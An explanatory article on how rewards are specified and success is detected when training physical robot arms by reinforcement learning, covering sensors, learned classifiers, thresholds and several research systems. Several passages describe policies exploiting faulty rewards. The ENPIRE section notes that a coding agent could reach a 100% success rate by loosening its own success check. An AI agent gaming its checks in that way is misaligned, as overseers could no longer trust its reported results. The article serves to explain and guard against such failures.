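# Reward Specification and Success Detection for Reinforcement Learning on Physical Robots

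## What a reward is and why a physical robot does not come with one

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the attempt. A learning algorithm then adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. In a computer game or a simulated world, the program that runs the world can also compute the reward. Robotics groups now train physical arms in the same way, on jobs such as plugging in connectors, hanging up coat hangers and unbuttoning shirts, but no such program exists to compute their reward. Somebody has to decide what the robot should be rewarded for (reward specification) and find a way to detect whether it happened (success detection).

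In a common test task called peg in hole, a robot arm has to push a peg held in its gripper into a matching hole in a board, much as a factory worker seats a plug or a memory module. Industrial Assembly Taskboard's *Peg in Hole Tasks*, the instructions for a standard test board, counts the attempt as a success if the peg is fully in the hole and does not shift when the robot lets go. Anyone standing at the table can check both conditions, but it is hard to check them reliably without a person there.

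### What the algorithm maximises

A robot's policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software system for training on real robots, describes a typical policy for peg insertion. Its input is a 128 by 128 pixel image from a wrist camera and 19 numbers for the gripper's pose (position and orientation), speed and forces. Ten times a second, it outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper. One attempt at the task is called an episode, or rollout. It starts with the peg above the board and ends with success, failure or a time limit, which in this set-up is 100 steps (ten seconds).

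At each step *t* the algorithm receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. What it tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here *H* is the last step and γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. The same policy produces a somewhat different episode each time, so the target is the average of *G* over many episodes.

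Suppose the reward is 1 at the step where the peg is seated and 0 at every other step, and the episode stops there. With γ equal to 1, a successful attempt has a return of 1 and a failed one a return of 0, so the average return is the fraction of attempts that succeed. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of training in these terms, as maximising the probability of success. A smaller γ also favours speed. Zang and colleagues use 0.96, so seating the peg after three seconds (30 steps) gives a return of 0.96<sup>30</sup>, about 0.29, and seating it after six seconds gives about 0.09.

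The formula contains nothing about pegs, so the algorithm gets all its information about the purpose of the task from *r<sub>t</sub>*. If a faulty reward function returns 1 when the peg lies beside the hole, the algorithm will train a policy that lays pegs beside holes, as efficiently as it would train one that inserts them.

### The same task in a simulator and on a table

To compute how a scene moves, a simulator has to store the pose of every object in it and work out every contact between them. Writing a success test is then easy. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.peg_insertion_side*, part of a library of simulated robot tasks, the program takes the position of the peg's head and expresses it in coordinates centred on the hole, with *x* running along the hole's axis. In metres, the test is one line:

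$$x \ge -0.015 \quad\text{and}\quad |y| \le R \quad\text{and}\quad |z| \le R$$

*R* is the half-width of the hole, which is 3 mm more than the half-width of the peg. The peg's head must be inside the hole and no more than 15 mm short of the middle of the box. A reward computed like this from the true state of the world, without a camera or guesswork, is called a ground-truth reward.

The stored poses also allow a scoring scheme that gives partial credit. ManiSkill's code gives up to 1 point for bringing the gripper to the peg, 1 for grasping it, up to 3 for lining it up with the hole and up to 5 for sliding it in, with a flat 10 on success. It gives the points for sliding in only once the gripper holds the peg and the peg is within a centimetre of the hole's axis. Most of these terms are distances the program can look up.

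The real arm, by contrast, supplies 19 numbers and one small picture, and none of the numbers is the position of the peg. We can infer that position from the gripper's, but only if the peg has not slipped between the fingers. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software suite for training real robots, attaches this condition to rewards computed from the arm's position. The condition does not always hold. In the peg-insertion set-up of *PAKT* (2026), the fingers keep the peg from falling out but let it move slightly, and the hole is only about 2 mm wider than the peg.

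The picture shows the peg as coloured pixels, each spanning about a millimetre if the picture covers 13 cm of the board. The board in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) has holes 21.8 mm deep, with clearances from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm. A peg resting on the rim of a hole differs from an inserted one mainly in height. That difference is hard to see from a wrist camera, which looks roughly straight down, often with the gripper in the way.

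Laboratories have added sensors to measure reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion-capture systems for tracking objects and accelerometers for sensing the state of a door. Each new task needs its own equipment. The alternative is to write a vision program that locates the relevant objects, such as a peg and a hole, but learning a policy directly from images was supposed to make such a program unnecessary. Singh and colleagues also observe that people often find it easier to judge whether a task has succeeded than to write a program that does so. Most methods that work without special equipment rely on this difference.

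### Kinds of reward and kinds of error

A success detector is any device or model that decides whether the task is done. For the peg, it might be a switch at the bottom of the hole or a neural network that looks at the wrist camera image. A success classifier is a neural network detector trained for one task on images that people have labelled as success or failure. A reward model is usually a broader learned model that scores images or video against a written instruction, such as "put the round peg in the round hole", so it can be applied to another task by changing the instruction. Many reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a large pretrained network that takes in images and text and produces text.

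A reward can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is given only on completion, for example 1 when a peg is seated in its hole and 0 otherwise. It is simple to state, but a peg that missed the hole by a millimetre gets the same 0 as a peg on the floor. A dense reward, such as ManiSkill's points scheme, is given at every step according to how far the task has progressed.

Without stored poses, a dense reward on a real robot needs a progress estimate, which is a score for how much of the task is complete at a given moment. The model in Hugging Face's *ROBOMETER* documentation outputs a progress score between 0 and 1 for every frame of video, along with a separate probability that the task has succeeded. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each whole episode a single progress score from 1 to 5. A peg left halfway in would then earn more than a peg on the floor, but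 the robot would still receive no reward until the attempt ended.

A value function predicts the reward still to come from the present state. It is easy to confuse with a progress estimate, because both can give a number for every frame. A progress estimate might give 0.7 both to a peg that is halfway into the hole and straight and to one that is halfway in but jammed at an angle. If the policy will reliably seat the straight peg 20 steps from now, the value of that state under the sparse reward and Zang and colleagues' discount is 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or 0.44. The jammed peg has to come out first, and if that raises the total to 60 steps, the value is 0.09. Some systems express value directly as time. With a reward of −1 for each step until success and no discount, the value is minus the expected number of steps left.

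Learned detectors usually output a probability rather than a yes or no, and the engineer picks a threshold above which it counts as success. *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, RLinf's guide for users of a common research arm, sets the threshold at 0.8. Suppose a classifier gives 0.95 to a properly seated peg, 0.83 to a peg standing on the rim and 0.75 to a seated peg in bad light. At 0.8, the peg on the rim earns a reward (a false positive) and the badly lit peg earns none (a false negative). Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove the false positive and lowering it to 0.7 would remove the false negative, but no threshold removes both, because the classifier scores the peg on the rim higher than the badly lit one.

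### One detector, three jobs

On a real robot, the detector that provides the reward commonly also ends the episode and supplies the success rate that researchers watch during training. The episode ends because the task is complete, for example once a peg has been inserted. In RLinf's set-up, a single classifier output both sets the reward and triggers the return to the starting position.

If a detector ends the episode too early, the policy can't practise recovering from mistakes. In the pen-in-bowl task of *Q-OIL* (2026), a robot that misses the bowl can often pick the pen up again and finish within the same attempt. Similarly, a peg on the rim of the hole may drop in after another second of wiggling.

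The same mistake inflates the success rate. If the detector accepts pegs resting on the rim, the policy earns rewards for them, the training curve rises, and no number in the run's log would reveal the error. Metaworld's *Evaluation* rules, which cover a set of simulated tasks, avoid part of this problem by using the reward to train the policy and a separate success flag to measure it. The simulator can compute both from the true state. On a physical table, a second, independent measurement usually requires a person to count the successes, so it is worth asking how the successes were counted in any reported rate, and by whom or what.

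### A person with a button

The simplest success detector is a person who watches each attempt and presses a button if the peg went in. Zang and colleagues do this for a bottle-cap tightening task, where an operator presses a foot pedal to record a success and puts everything back by hand before the next try. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on a person to judge success in its plug and USB insertion tasks. In 2019, Singh and colleagues considered it impractical to label every episode by hand, but people evidently still find it practical for short training runs on a single arm.

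A person judging attempts needs no training data or special fixture, can lean in to look from the side, and can apply both of the taskboard's conditions without anyone coding them. But the job takes constant attention. If every attempt ran to the ten-second limit and the peg returned to its start instantly, an hour of training would require 360 verdicts. Each takes little effort, but the operator can do nothing else in between, and one who looks away has to guess or throw the episode out. Four arms would need four times as many verdicts. A person also cannot supply a dense reward, which at ten steps a second would mean ten scores a second. Even a single button press comes late, because half a second of reaction time puts the reward five steps after the moment it rewards.

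Five answers compete to replace the button.

- Sensors and fixtures measure success directly. SERL's *real franka* guide, for instance, compares the gripper's pose with a target pose that someone has measured in advance.
- A success classifier moves the button presses to before training, when people label example images of the one task, and then gives the verdicts itself.
- A goal image replaces labels with a picture of the finished task, and the reward is the similarity between that picture and the present view, an approach that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) applied to connectors.
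- A general vision-language model judges a video of the attempt against a written instruction, either as it comes (one method in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* takes as its reward the log-probability that the model assigns to the word "True") or after further training on robot video.
- A value function learned from labelled robot experience spreads the verdict on a whole episode over its steps, which addresses a mismatch that Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out: an episode yields one success or failure, while the update to the policy needs a signal for every step.

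Their advocates disagree about whether a final yes or no is enough. Luo, Xu and their co-authors reward only completion and rely on human demonstrations and corrections to get the robot near the hole, partly because a reward for progress takes time to design and must be redesigned for each task. Others doubt that a robot can learn efficiently when almost every attempt gets zero reward. Advocates also disagree about how much harm a false positive does compared with a false negative, since a policy can drift towards behaviour that the detector wrongly marks as success (reward exploitation).

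Another dispute is whether a reward model that scores well on recorded videos will also work well in training. Teams would like to test on recordings first because training takes days of robot time. One reason for doubt is that the policy keeps changing. After some hours it may bring the peg in faster or at an angle that appears in none of the labelled images, so a detector that was accurate on the first day may need retraining on the third. Before each new attempt, the robot or a person also has to pull the peg out and return it to the start. If the robot does this, it needs a second detector to confirm that the peg is back, and if a person does it, that person is still at the table and free to press the success button.

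## Measuring success with sensors and fixtures

The simplest success detector for a USB plug is the plug's own wiring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, the robot received a reward of 1 when a signal came through the connection and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to label images or choose a threshold. With human demonstrations, the policy learned from this reward to insert the plug every time, as long as the socket was exactly in its expected position. Without demonstrations or a hand-written controller to build on, the best success rate was 44%.

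Building the workcell (the arm, its table and everything bolted to it) so that success is measured physically makes success detection more reliable. Whether current flows through a connector doesn't depend on the lighting, the camera's position, or the direction from which the policy brings in the plug. A neural network trained on pictures of success may misjudge the result when any of these change, because its output depends on how closely a new picture resembles the old ones. An electrical check is also hard for a policy to exploit, because almost everything that produces a live USB connection involves a plug in a socket. Each check requires practically no human labor, so the robot can work through the night.

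Few tasks have a signal this good. Even in that study, the team could detect the connection automatically for only one of its three connectors. For most other tasks, an engineer has to choose a sensor measurement that usually indicates success, then find out how often it is wrong.

### The instruments and how they fail

Most electric grippers report the distance between their fingers. If the fingers close on nothing, the reading falls to about zero, so a wider reading suggests that the robot is holding something. *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) scores every grasp this way for an industrial arm that empties bins of 50 parts. But the reading can't always distinguish one part from two hooked together, because both can hold the fingers equally far apart, and in rare cases people had to put tangled parts back by hand. A thin object, such as a sheet of card, leaves the fingers almost closed, so a successful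 grasp can be scored as a miss.

A finger caught on the bin wall also gives a wide reading. To avoid this, the robot in *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020), an account of a robot assembly competition, lifts the gripper out of the bin and tries to close it again before reading the width. The team's precision gripper did not report its width accurately enough for this, so the robot held that gripper in front of a red table tennis racket while a camera checked the average colour. For the suction tool, the team measured air pressure in the tube, which drops when an object seals the cup.

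The current in a gripper's motor indicates how hard the fingers are pushing, because an electric motor's torque rises with its current. A sudden drop in current during a lift suggests the object has slipped out. However, a jammed finger can draw as much current as one pressing on an object.

For insertion tasks, the arm's joint sensors give the gripper's height. In SERL, Luo and colleagues trained an arm to fit a component into a circuit board, computing the reward from the gripper's position. After 20 minutes of training, the policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. The position measurement is precise but valid only while the part doesn't slip in the gripper.

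A force sensor in the wrist registers contact, but a peg pressed against the rim of a hole pushes back on the arm just as a peg at the bottom does, so a force threshold is useful only together with a depth measurement. Force readings also drift. In the connector experiments, the robot recalibrated them before every attempt, which removed a bias and the effect of the arm's pose. Wrist sensors are often too coarse to weigh light objects. *Multi-Object Grasping* (2021) gives the accuracy of its arm's sensor as 4 newtons, which is 50 to 200 times the weight of each ping-pong ball, foam cube or fortune cookie the robot was picking up.

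A scale under the container can help check that the robot has picked up the right item. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018) describes an entry in Amazon's 2017 robot picking contest that used this method. After each lift, the system compared the item's measured and expected weights and accepted the pick if they differed by less than 5 g or 10%. The team added this check because its robot had picked up misidentified items the year before, and each mistake had led to others. The scale can also detect when the robot picks up two items at once, although two 4 g items would pass as one.

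A limit switch is a button that a part presses when it arrives, such as at the bottom of a hole or the back of a drawer. It is cheap and provides an immediate binary signal. However, a fingertip or the wrong peg can also press it, and dirt can hold it closed.

Engineers can also track the object itself. One way is to attach a fiducial marker, a printed pattern of known size, and calculate the object's position and tilt from a single camera's image. Motion capture usually does this with several cameras and small reflective balls. Both methods come close to providing the object poses that a simulator stores. However, someone has to attach markers to every object, and the gripper tends to hide them in the last centimetre of an insertion, when the measurement matters most.

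For a walking robot, the reward often depends on forward speed, which is hard to measure on board. Software can estimate speed by adding up an inertial sensor's acceleration readings, but a hard footfall can leave an error in the estimate. A downward-facing optical-flow sensor measures how fast the ground slides past and scales the result by its height, but this estimate becomes unreliable when the sensor dips too close to the floor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) models both faults in simulation by adding a reward bonus under the conditions that would corrupt the sensor. A standard learning algorithm trained with a bonus for hard impacts at speed performed worse on the true reward than one trained without it.

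### How Google's robots scored their own grasps

Google's grasping experiments of 2016 and 2018 relied on a gripper reading and a comparison of two photographs. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, collected about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, with between 6 and 14 arms running at a time. They used the attempts to train a network that predicts whether a given movement of the gripper will end in a successful grasp. People put objects in the bins and switched the system on, but they labelled nothing. The robots scored each attempt in four steps:

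1. The robot closed its gripper and read the position of the fingers. A reading above 1 cm counted as a success.
2. It lifted the arm out of the camera's view and photographed the bin.
3. It opened the gripper over the bin, so that anything in it fell out.
4. It photographed the bin again, and software compared the two pictures. If they differed, something had fallen in, so the robot must have been holding it.

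The team added the drop test because the gripper reading often missed thin objects. The test could not cancel a grasp that the reading had already counted, so it could correct false negatives but not false positives. For example, a finger wedged open against the bin could still have counted as a grasp. The bins had sloping sides to keep objects from getting stuck in corners. The fingers wore unevenly over the months, but with a threshold as generous as 1 cm, a little wear would not have mattered much.

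*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a grasping policy by reinforcement learning on seven arms, using 580,000 attempts and about 800 robot hours. It left out the finger reading and relied on the two photographs. The reward was 1 if the pictures differed by more than a threshold and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the last to encourage speed. The policy also decided when to end the episode, and it earned the reward only if the gripper was above a set height at that moment. This requirement exposed weak grasps, because objects tend to fall out during the lift. In one test, the robot lifted a toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the episode, but the octopus slipped out as the arm kept rising, and the drop test correctly scored the attempt as a failure.

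The final policy succeeded on 96% of grasps of objects it had not seen before. The team examined 28 recorded failures and found that 3 were successes the picture comparison had missed. Judging by the arithmetic, the 28 probably came from the main test of 714 grasps, in which case correcting the 3 errors raises the success rate from 96.1% to 96.5%. Kalashnikov and his co-authors conclude that a very good policy can be learned from a slightly noisy reward. But they describe checking only the failures, which cannot reveal false positives. For example, if a pile of objects settled between the two photographs, an empty gripper could have been scored as a success.

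The drop test is hard to fool because it checks whether an object falls when the gripper opens, and none will if the gripper had only a wedged finger and no object. Dropping the object also returns it to the bin for the next attempt, a convenience few other tasks offer.

### Success checks written by coding agents

An engineer had to design each of these checks. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, gave that work to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. A person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and sets targets for the check's precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded), recall (the share of real successes that the check accepts) and delay. The agent then writes a program, tests it on the recordings, studies the errors and revises the program.

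For the cable-tie task, the team kept the labelled recordings as a test set. The agent could study its errors on them, but it could not train on them or change how the score was computed. A program revised repeatedly after looking at the same errors still tends to fit those recordings, so its final score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new ones. Once the check is finished, the agents that later improve the policy cannot edit it. Otherwise, an agent told to reach a 100% success rate could do so by loosening the check.

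One task was to insert pins into holes 4 mm across. The agent checked for success by combining three signals: how well the pin's tip lined up with the hole in the camera image, how deep the pin had gone, judged by the gripper's height, and the estimated force at the end of the arm. Each signal covers a weakness in the others. A pin hovering above the hole can look aligned, a gripper that has lost its pin can still reach the right height, and a pin jammed on the rim pushes back on the arm.

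The check for fastening a cable tie used cameras alone. The ENPIRE agent called SAM3, a vision model that outlines objects named in text, to find the strap and the head of the tie. It then used geometry to test whether the strap passed through the head, with one view from above and one from the right. The agent got this check to run in under 150 milliseconds, or four to five steps of a policy that acts 30 times a second. From a single angle, a strap lying across the head can look much like one threaded through it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same problem in a 2017 experiment, where people judged a robot claw's grasps from one viewpoint. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

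The team ran up to eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent. The agents tried different training methods and shared code through Git. Xiao and his co-authors report a 99% success rate on pushing a T-shaped block into place, organising pins in a box and cutting a cable tie, and 100% on pin insertion. Going from one station to eight cut the time needed to reach a near-perfect pin-insertion policy from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. All three of the coding agents they compared solved the T-shaped block task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot.

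These success rates come from episodes that allow eight retries. If eight tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of them would complete 99% of episodes. The tries are not independent, because the robot can see what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill. But retries also give the success check more chances to be wrong. If the check ran after every try and wrongly accepted 2% of failures, a policy that failed eight times in a row would still have a 15% chance of recording a success.

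ENPIRE shows that agents can write checks good enough to train on. It reports the delay of the cable-tie check but no error rate for either check, and a few minutes of video is too little to establish that an error rate is low. Five minutes of ten-second attempts gives 30 examples. If 15 of them are failures and the check rejects all 15, its false positive rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence).

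### A detector for the peg

Suppose an engineer needs a physical check that a peg is fully inserted in a hole 21.8 mm deep. She fits a small switch in the floor of the hole that closes when the peg comes within half a millimetre of the bottom. She also measures the gripper's height, which must be within 2 mm of the height she recorded with the peg properly seated. This tolerance allows for the peg slipping slightly in the fingers. A peg resting on the rim would leave the gripper about 20 mm too high, well outside the tolerance.

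Requiring both the switch and the gripper height to indicate success removes most false positives, because the two measurements fail for different reasons. Grit can hold the switch closed, and a gripper that has dropped its peg can still reach the right height. If the first happens on 1 in 100 failed attempts, the second on 1 in 50, and the two are independent, both happen on 1 in 5,000. Requiring both also increases false negatives. If each measurement misses 1% of real successes, the pair misses about 2%.

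Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, though, so a policy's failures are not random. A policy that dropped the peg might learn to press the switch with a fingertip. The gripper would then be lower than with a seated peg, so the height check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

Both conditions must hold for half a second (the dwell time), or five steps at ten steps a second. This rules out a peg that touches the bottom and bounces back. The gripper then opens, and the switch must stay closed for another half second, since a properly inserted peg should not shift when the robot lets go. The robot receives its reward only after passing this second check.

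The two readings also have to come from the same moment. The switch reading might arrive almost instantly while the gripper's height arrives 50 milliseconds late. At 50 mm per second, the gripper moves 2.5 mm in that time, which is more than the tolerance. The system therefore needs to timestamp each reading when it is measured, using a shared clock, and compare readings with matching times.

Every morning, the operator seats a reference peg ten times and rests it on the rim ten times. The detector should accept the first ten and reject the others. The operator also records the gripper's height with the peg seated, and a change of more than half a millimetre since the previous day suggests that the board or the arm has moved. If the morning test fails, every result since the last morning it passed is in doubt. Twenty trials will catch a broken switch but not a rare error. Even a detector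 that wrongly accepted one rim peg in five would reject all ten on about one morning in nine.

### Costs and limits

All this work produces a detector for only one peg and one hole. A factory that repeats the same insertion for years can justify that effort more easily than a laboratory that changes tasks every month. Researchers often still have people judge success, even for rigid parts. In *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, a human operator judges whether the robot has inserted a plug, a memory module or an Ethernet connector. Coding agents reduce the programming a detector requires, but somebody still has to install the cameras and record the examples.

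Deciding what a sensor should measure is often hard with soft materials. A folded shirt weighs the same as a crumpled one, and no single marker can describe its shape. A scale under a glass can measure how much water the robot has poured in, but not how much it has spilled on the table. SERL based its circuit-board reward on the arm's position, but used image classifiers for routing a flexible cable and for moving an object between bins. Sensors are even harder to use in homes, because the furniture and objects vary and few residents would want switches in every drawer.

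Keeping measurements comparable over time also requires maintenance, since force sensors drift and fingers wear down. Sometimes the task itself changes. In the connector experiments, the USB adapter became smoother and easier to insert with use, so the team replaced it periodically. Otherwise, the success rate could have risen without any improvement in the policy.

The most serious objection to measuring success with sensors is that a policy can trigger a sensor without doing the task. For instance, if the reward depends only on finger width, a policy can earn it by jamming a finger against the side of the bin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, lists a robot that learns to trigger a sensor among its practical examples of reward exploitation.

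A sensor may also work well for a long time before a policy finds such a gap. In one simulated task in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, random movements were very unlikely to produce a policy that exploited the corrupted reward. But once a target fell by chance in the region where the reward was corrupted, the learning algorithm consistently found the exploit. The absence of exploits in the first days of training is therefore weak evidence that a sensor is safe. Unlike someone using a neural network, though, the engineer can list most of the things that would close a switch and try them before training starts.

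## Training a success classifier for each task

A person can usually tell from a photograph whether a memory module is properly seated in its slot. A small neural network can learn to make the same judgement from about 1,200 labelled pictures, which take about five minutes to record. Luo and colleagues report these figures for HIL-SERL (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), a system in which people demonstrate a task and then correct the robot as it trains. With such a classifier, nobody has to install a switch or work out which measurement indicates success. The method also works on cables and belts, whose shape few sensors can measure.

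Such a classifier works for only one task in one workcell, and its advocates accept that limit because it makes the problem much easier. The network only has to separate pictures of this slot with the memory module seated from pictures without it. That requires neither a general concept of a memory module nor the ability to follow written instructions. General reward models have a harder task, and *Robometer* (2026), which introduced one such model, reports that another, RoboReward, often gave its top score when the robot was handling the wrong object.

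A small network is also fast. *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl, 2021) reports that its network took 5 to 6 milliseconds per picture on a laptop processor, in a simulated task where a robot grabs and lifts a cube. A policy that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds between actions, so the robot can check for success at every step.

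### Recording and labelling the pictures

An operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction, and presses a button when the task is complete. The software saves the camera pictures and uses the button presses to label them 1 (success) or 0 (failure). HIL-SERL collects 200 success pictures and 1,000 failure pictures from about ten attempts of ten seconds each. *PAKT*, a September 2026 system from Nvidia that builds on HIL-SERL, collects about 1,500 success pictures and 3,000 failure pictures for each task, which would take seven and a half minutes to record at ten pictures a second.

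The data are less varied than these counts suggest. Ten attempts produce 200 pictures of success, but each attempt's 20 or so pictures are taken a tenth of a second apart while the part sits still, so the classifier in effect learns from ten examples of success. Changing the grasp or the arm's final position between attempts probably adds more variety than holding the button down for longer.

Near-identical pictures can also make a test too easy, because if the pictures are split at random, nearly every one in the test set will have a near-duplicate in the training set. Mouliets and colleagues recorded their 6,400 pictures in ten sessions, changed the arm's position between sessions, and kept one session for testing. Their classifiers averaged 98% accuracy on that session. They attributed this partly to the simulated scene being much simpler than a real one.

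The timing of the button also affects the labels. At ten pictures a second, an operator who presses half a second late labels five pictures of a seated part as failures, and one who lets go half a second late labels five pictures of a part on its way out as successes. These pictures are the nearest to the boundary that the classifier has to learn, so they are worth checking by hand or deleting.

### Cameras, crops and the network

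Luo and colleagues prefer cameras on the robot's wrist and add side cameras where the wrist view leaves something out. The classifier can use different cameras from the policy. To fit a timing belt over two pulleys, HIL-SERL's policy uses two wrist cameras and two side cameras, while the classifier uses only the side cameras. In the USB task, the policy uses three views and the classifier uses only the side view.

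The software then crops each picture to the 4 cm around the slot and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels, which leaves about three pixels per millimetre. Without the crop, a pixel can span a whole millimetre of the board, and a half-millimetre gap under a module disappears.

The network's backbone is a ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It turns each picture into a list of numbers describing edges, textures and shapes, and a two-layer head turns that list into a single score. *PAKT* freezes the backbone, so training changes only the layers added on top of it. This makes sense when all the pictures come from a handful of attempts, because if the whole network were trained, it could memorise them. But if the frozen features are the same for a seated module and a nearly seated one, the head cannot learn to tell them apart.

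The head's score *f*(*o*) for a picture *o* can be any number, and the sigmoid function converts it to a probability of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(o)}}$$

Training adjusts the head to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pictures:

$$L = -\,y \log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here *y* is the label. A picture of a seated module adds 0.11 to the total if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the classifier gives it 0.1. Both HIL-SERL and *PAKT* run only 100 training iterations.

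### Turning the probability into a reward

In SERL, the forerunner of HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues define the reward as the logarithm of the classifier's probability:

$$r = \log p$$

An image with a 0.99 probability of success gets a reward of −0.01, one with 0.5 gets −0.69, and one with 0.01 gets −4.6. Because every step before success has a negative reward, the policy gets a higher total reward by succeeding sooner. Failures that look more like success also get higher rewards than those that look less like it.

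That credit doesn't reliably measure progress. The labels mark only whether each picture shows a success, so the classifier isn't trained to score a peg 1 cm from the hole higher than one 10 cm away. A failure's score depends on how much it looks like a success, and a policy can raise its reward by moving the gripper in front of the hole. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy may find states that the classifier wrongly rates as probable successes. SERL therefore includes an option called VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier on pictures collected while running the policy, labeled as failures.

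A reward that is always negative can also encourage the policy to end an episode early. Suppose a hard collision stops the arm and ends the episode with no added penalty. At −4.6 per step with no discount, inserting the peg after 60 steps gives a total reward of about −276, while crashing after 5 steps gives −23. An engineer using this reward has to add a large penalty for crashing or keep adding the per-step reward after a crash.

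HIL-SERL and *PAKT* use a threshold instead. In *PAKT*, the rule is:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p > 0.85 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy now gains nothing by raising the classifier's success probability from 0.01 to 0.5. To exploit the classifier, it has to find a failure that scores above 0.85. Each episode's reward is also easy to interpret, because it records whether the classifier accepted the attempt. However, if the episode ends at the first reward, one misclassified image is enough to record a false success.

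A thresholded reward also gives the robot no guidance until it first succeeds. Luo and colleagues tried HIL-SERL without human demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and the policy failed every time on all three. The log-probability might have provided some guidance, but neither SERL nor HIL-SERL reports comparing the two rewards.

Mouliets and colleagues used the classifier's success probability as the reward and found that policies which finished sooner earned less. The probability is positive at every step, so an arm that hovers near success keeps collecting reward, while an arm that finishes the task ends the episode and collects no more. One of their policies succeeded in 97% of attempts with an average reward of 1.8, while another succeeded in only 80% but had an average reward of 2.5.

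### Which failures to record

The easiest failures to record are the least useful. During training, each picture pushes the head's score up or down by an amount proportional to the classifier's error, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = p - y$$

For a failure, *y* is 0, so the push equals the probability of success that the classifier gives the picture. After a little training, a picture of the arm waving in mid-air might get 0.001, while one of a half-inserted module might still get 0.9. The second picture then pushes 900 times as hard, so adding another thousand pictures of the arm in mid-air would have about as much effect as that one picture of the half-inserted module.

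The *PAKT* team deliberately recorded memory modules that were only partly inserted, had one end lower than the other, or were touching the wrong slot. Memory slots sit side by side on a motherboard and look alike, so a classifier that has never seen the wrong slot labelled as a failure may well accept it. Other near misses follow from the definition of success. HIL-SERL's USB task requires the robot to insert the connector and then let go of it, so the training set also needs images of a fully inserted connector still in the gripper, labelled as failures. The HIL-SERL team also records extra examples when it finds the classifier producing false positives or false negatives.

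The gripper often hides the hole from the camera at the end of an insertion. If every training image with the gripper in that position is labeled a success, the classifier may learn that the position itself means success, and would then reward an empty gripper pressed against the board. To prevent this, the operator can record failures with the gripper in the same position, such as when it has dropped the peg or the peg is stuck on the rim.

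Sometimes successes and failures look identical because the gripper hides the only difference. The classifier then minimizes the loss by giving each of these images a probability equal to the share of successes among them. If half are successes, they all get about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.85 rejects every one. More pictures from the same camera won't help, but a side camera might.

A classifier can also learn to rely on features unrelated to the task. In *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), a Google project that trained seven robots on 12 tasks, people arranged objects by hand to show what success looked like. If hands appeared more often in the images of success, the classifier could learn to predict success from the presence of hands. The team therefore recorded videos of success and failure in pairs, with the same hands, bins and background in both. In *PAKT*, the operator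 guided the arm by pushing it and kept both hands above the robot and out of the wrist cameras' view.

### What robots have learned from these rewards

With SERL's classifiers, the robot learned in 31 minutes to press a cable into a clip. It took 105 minutes to learn to move an object from one bin to another, including the time to train a second policy to put the object back. Training for each task started from 20 human demonstrations, and Luo and colleagues report that the robot succeeded in all 100 test trials on each. On the cable task, its success rate was five times that of a policy trained to copy 100 demonstrations.

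HIL-SERL extended the method to harder assembly tasks, including some that need two arms. The table lists each classifier's cameras, its accuracy on labelled test images, and the policy's training time.

| Task | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Policy training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 2 wrist | 97% | 1.5 hours |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 2 wrist, 1 side | 95% | 1 hour |
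| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 1 side | 96% | 2.5 hours |
| Pressing a USB cable into a clip | 2 wrist | 97% | 1.25 hours |
| Fitting two shelf side panels | 2 side for each | 97% | 2 and 1.75 hours |
| Fitting the shelf's top panel | 3 side | 95% | 1 hour |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 wrist, 1 side | 98% | 2 hours |
| Passing an object between arms | 1 side | 99% | 2.5 hours |
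| Fitting a timing belt | 2 side | 96% | 6 hours |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 wrist | 97% | 1 hour |

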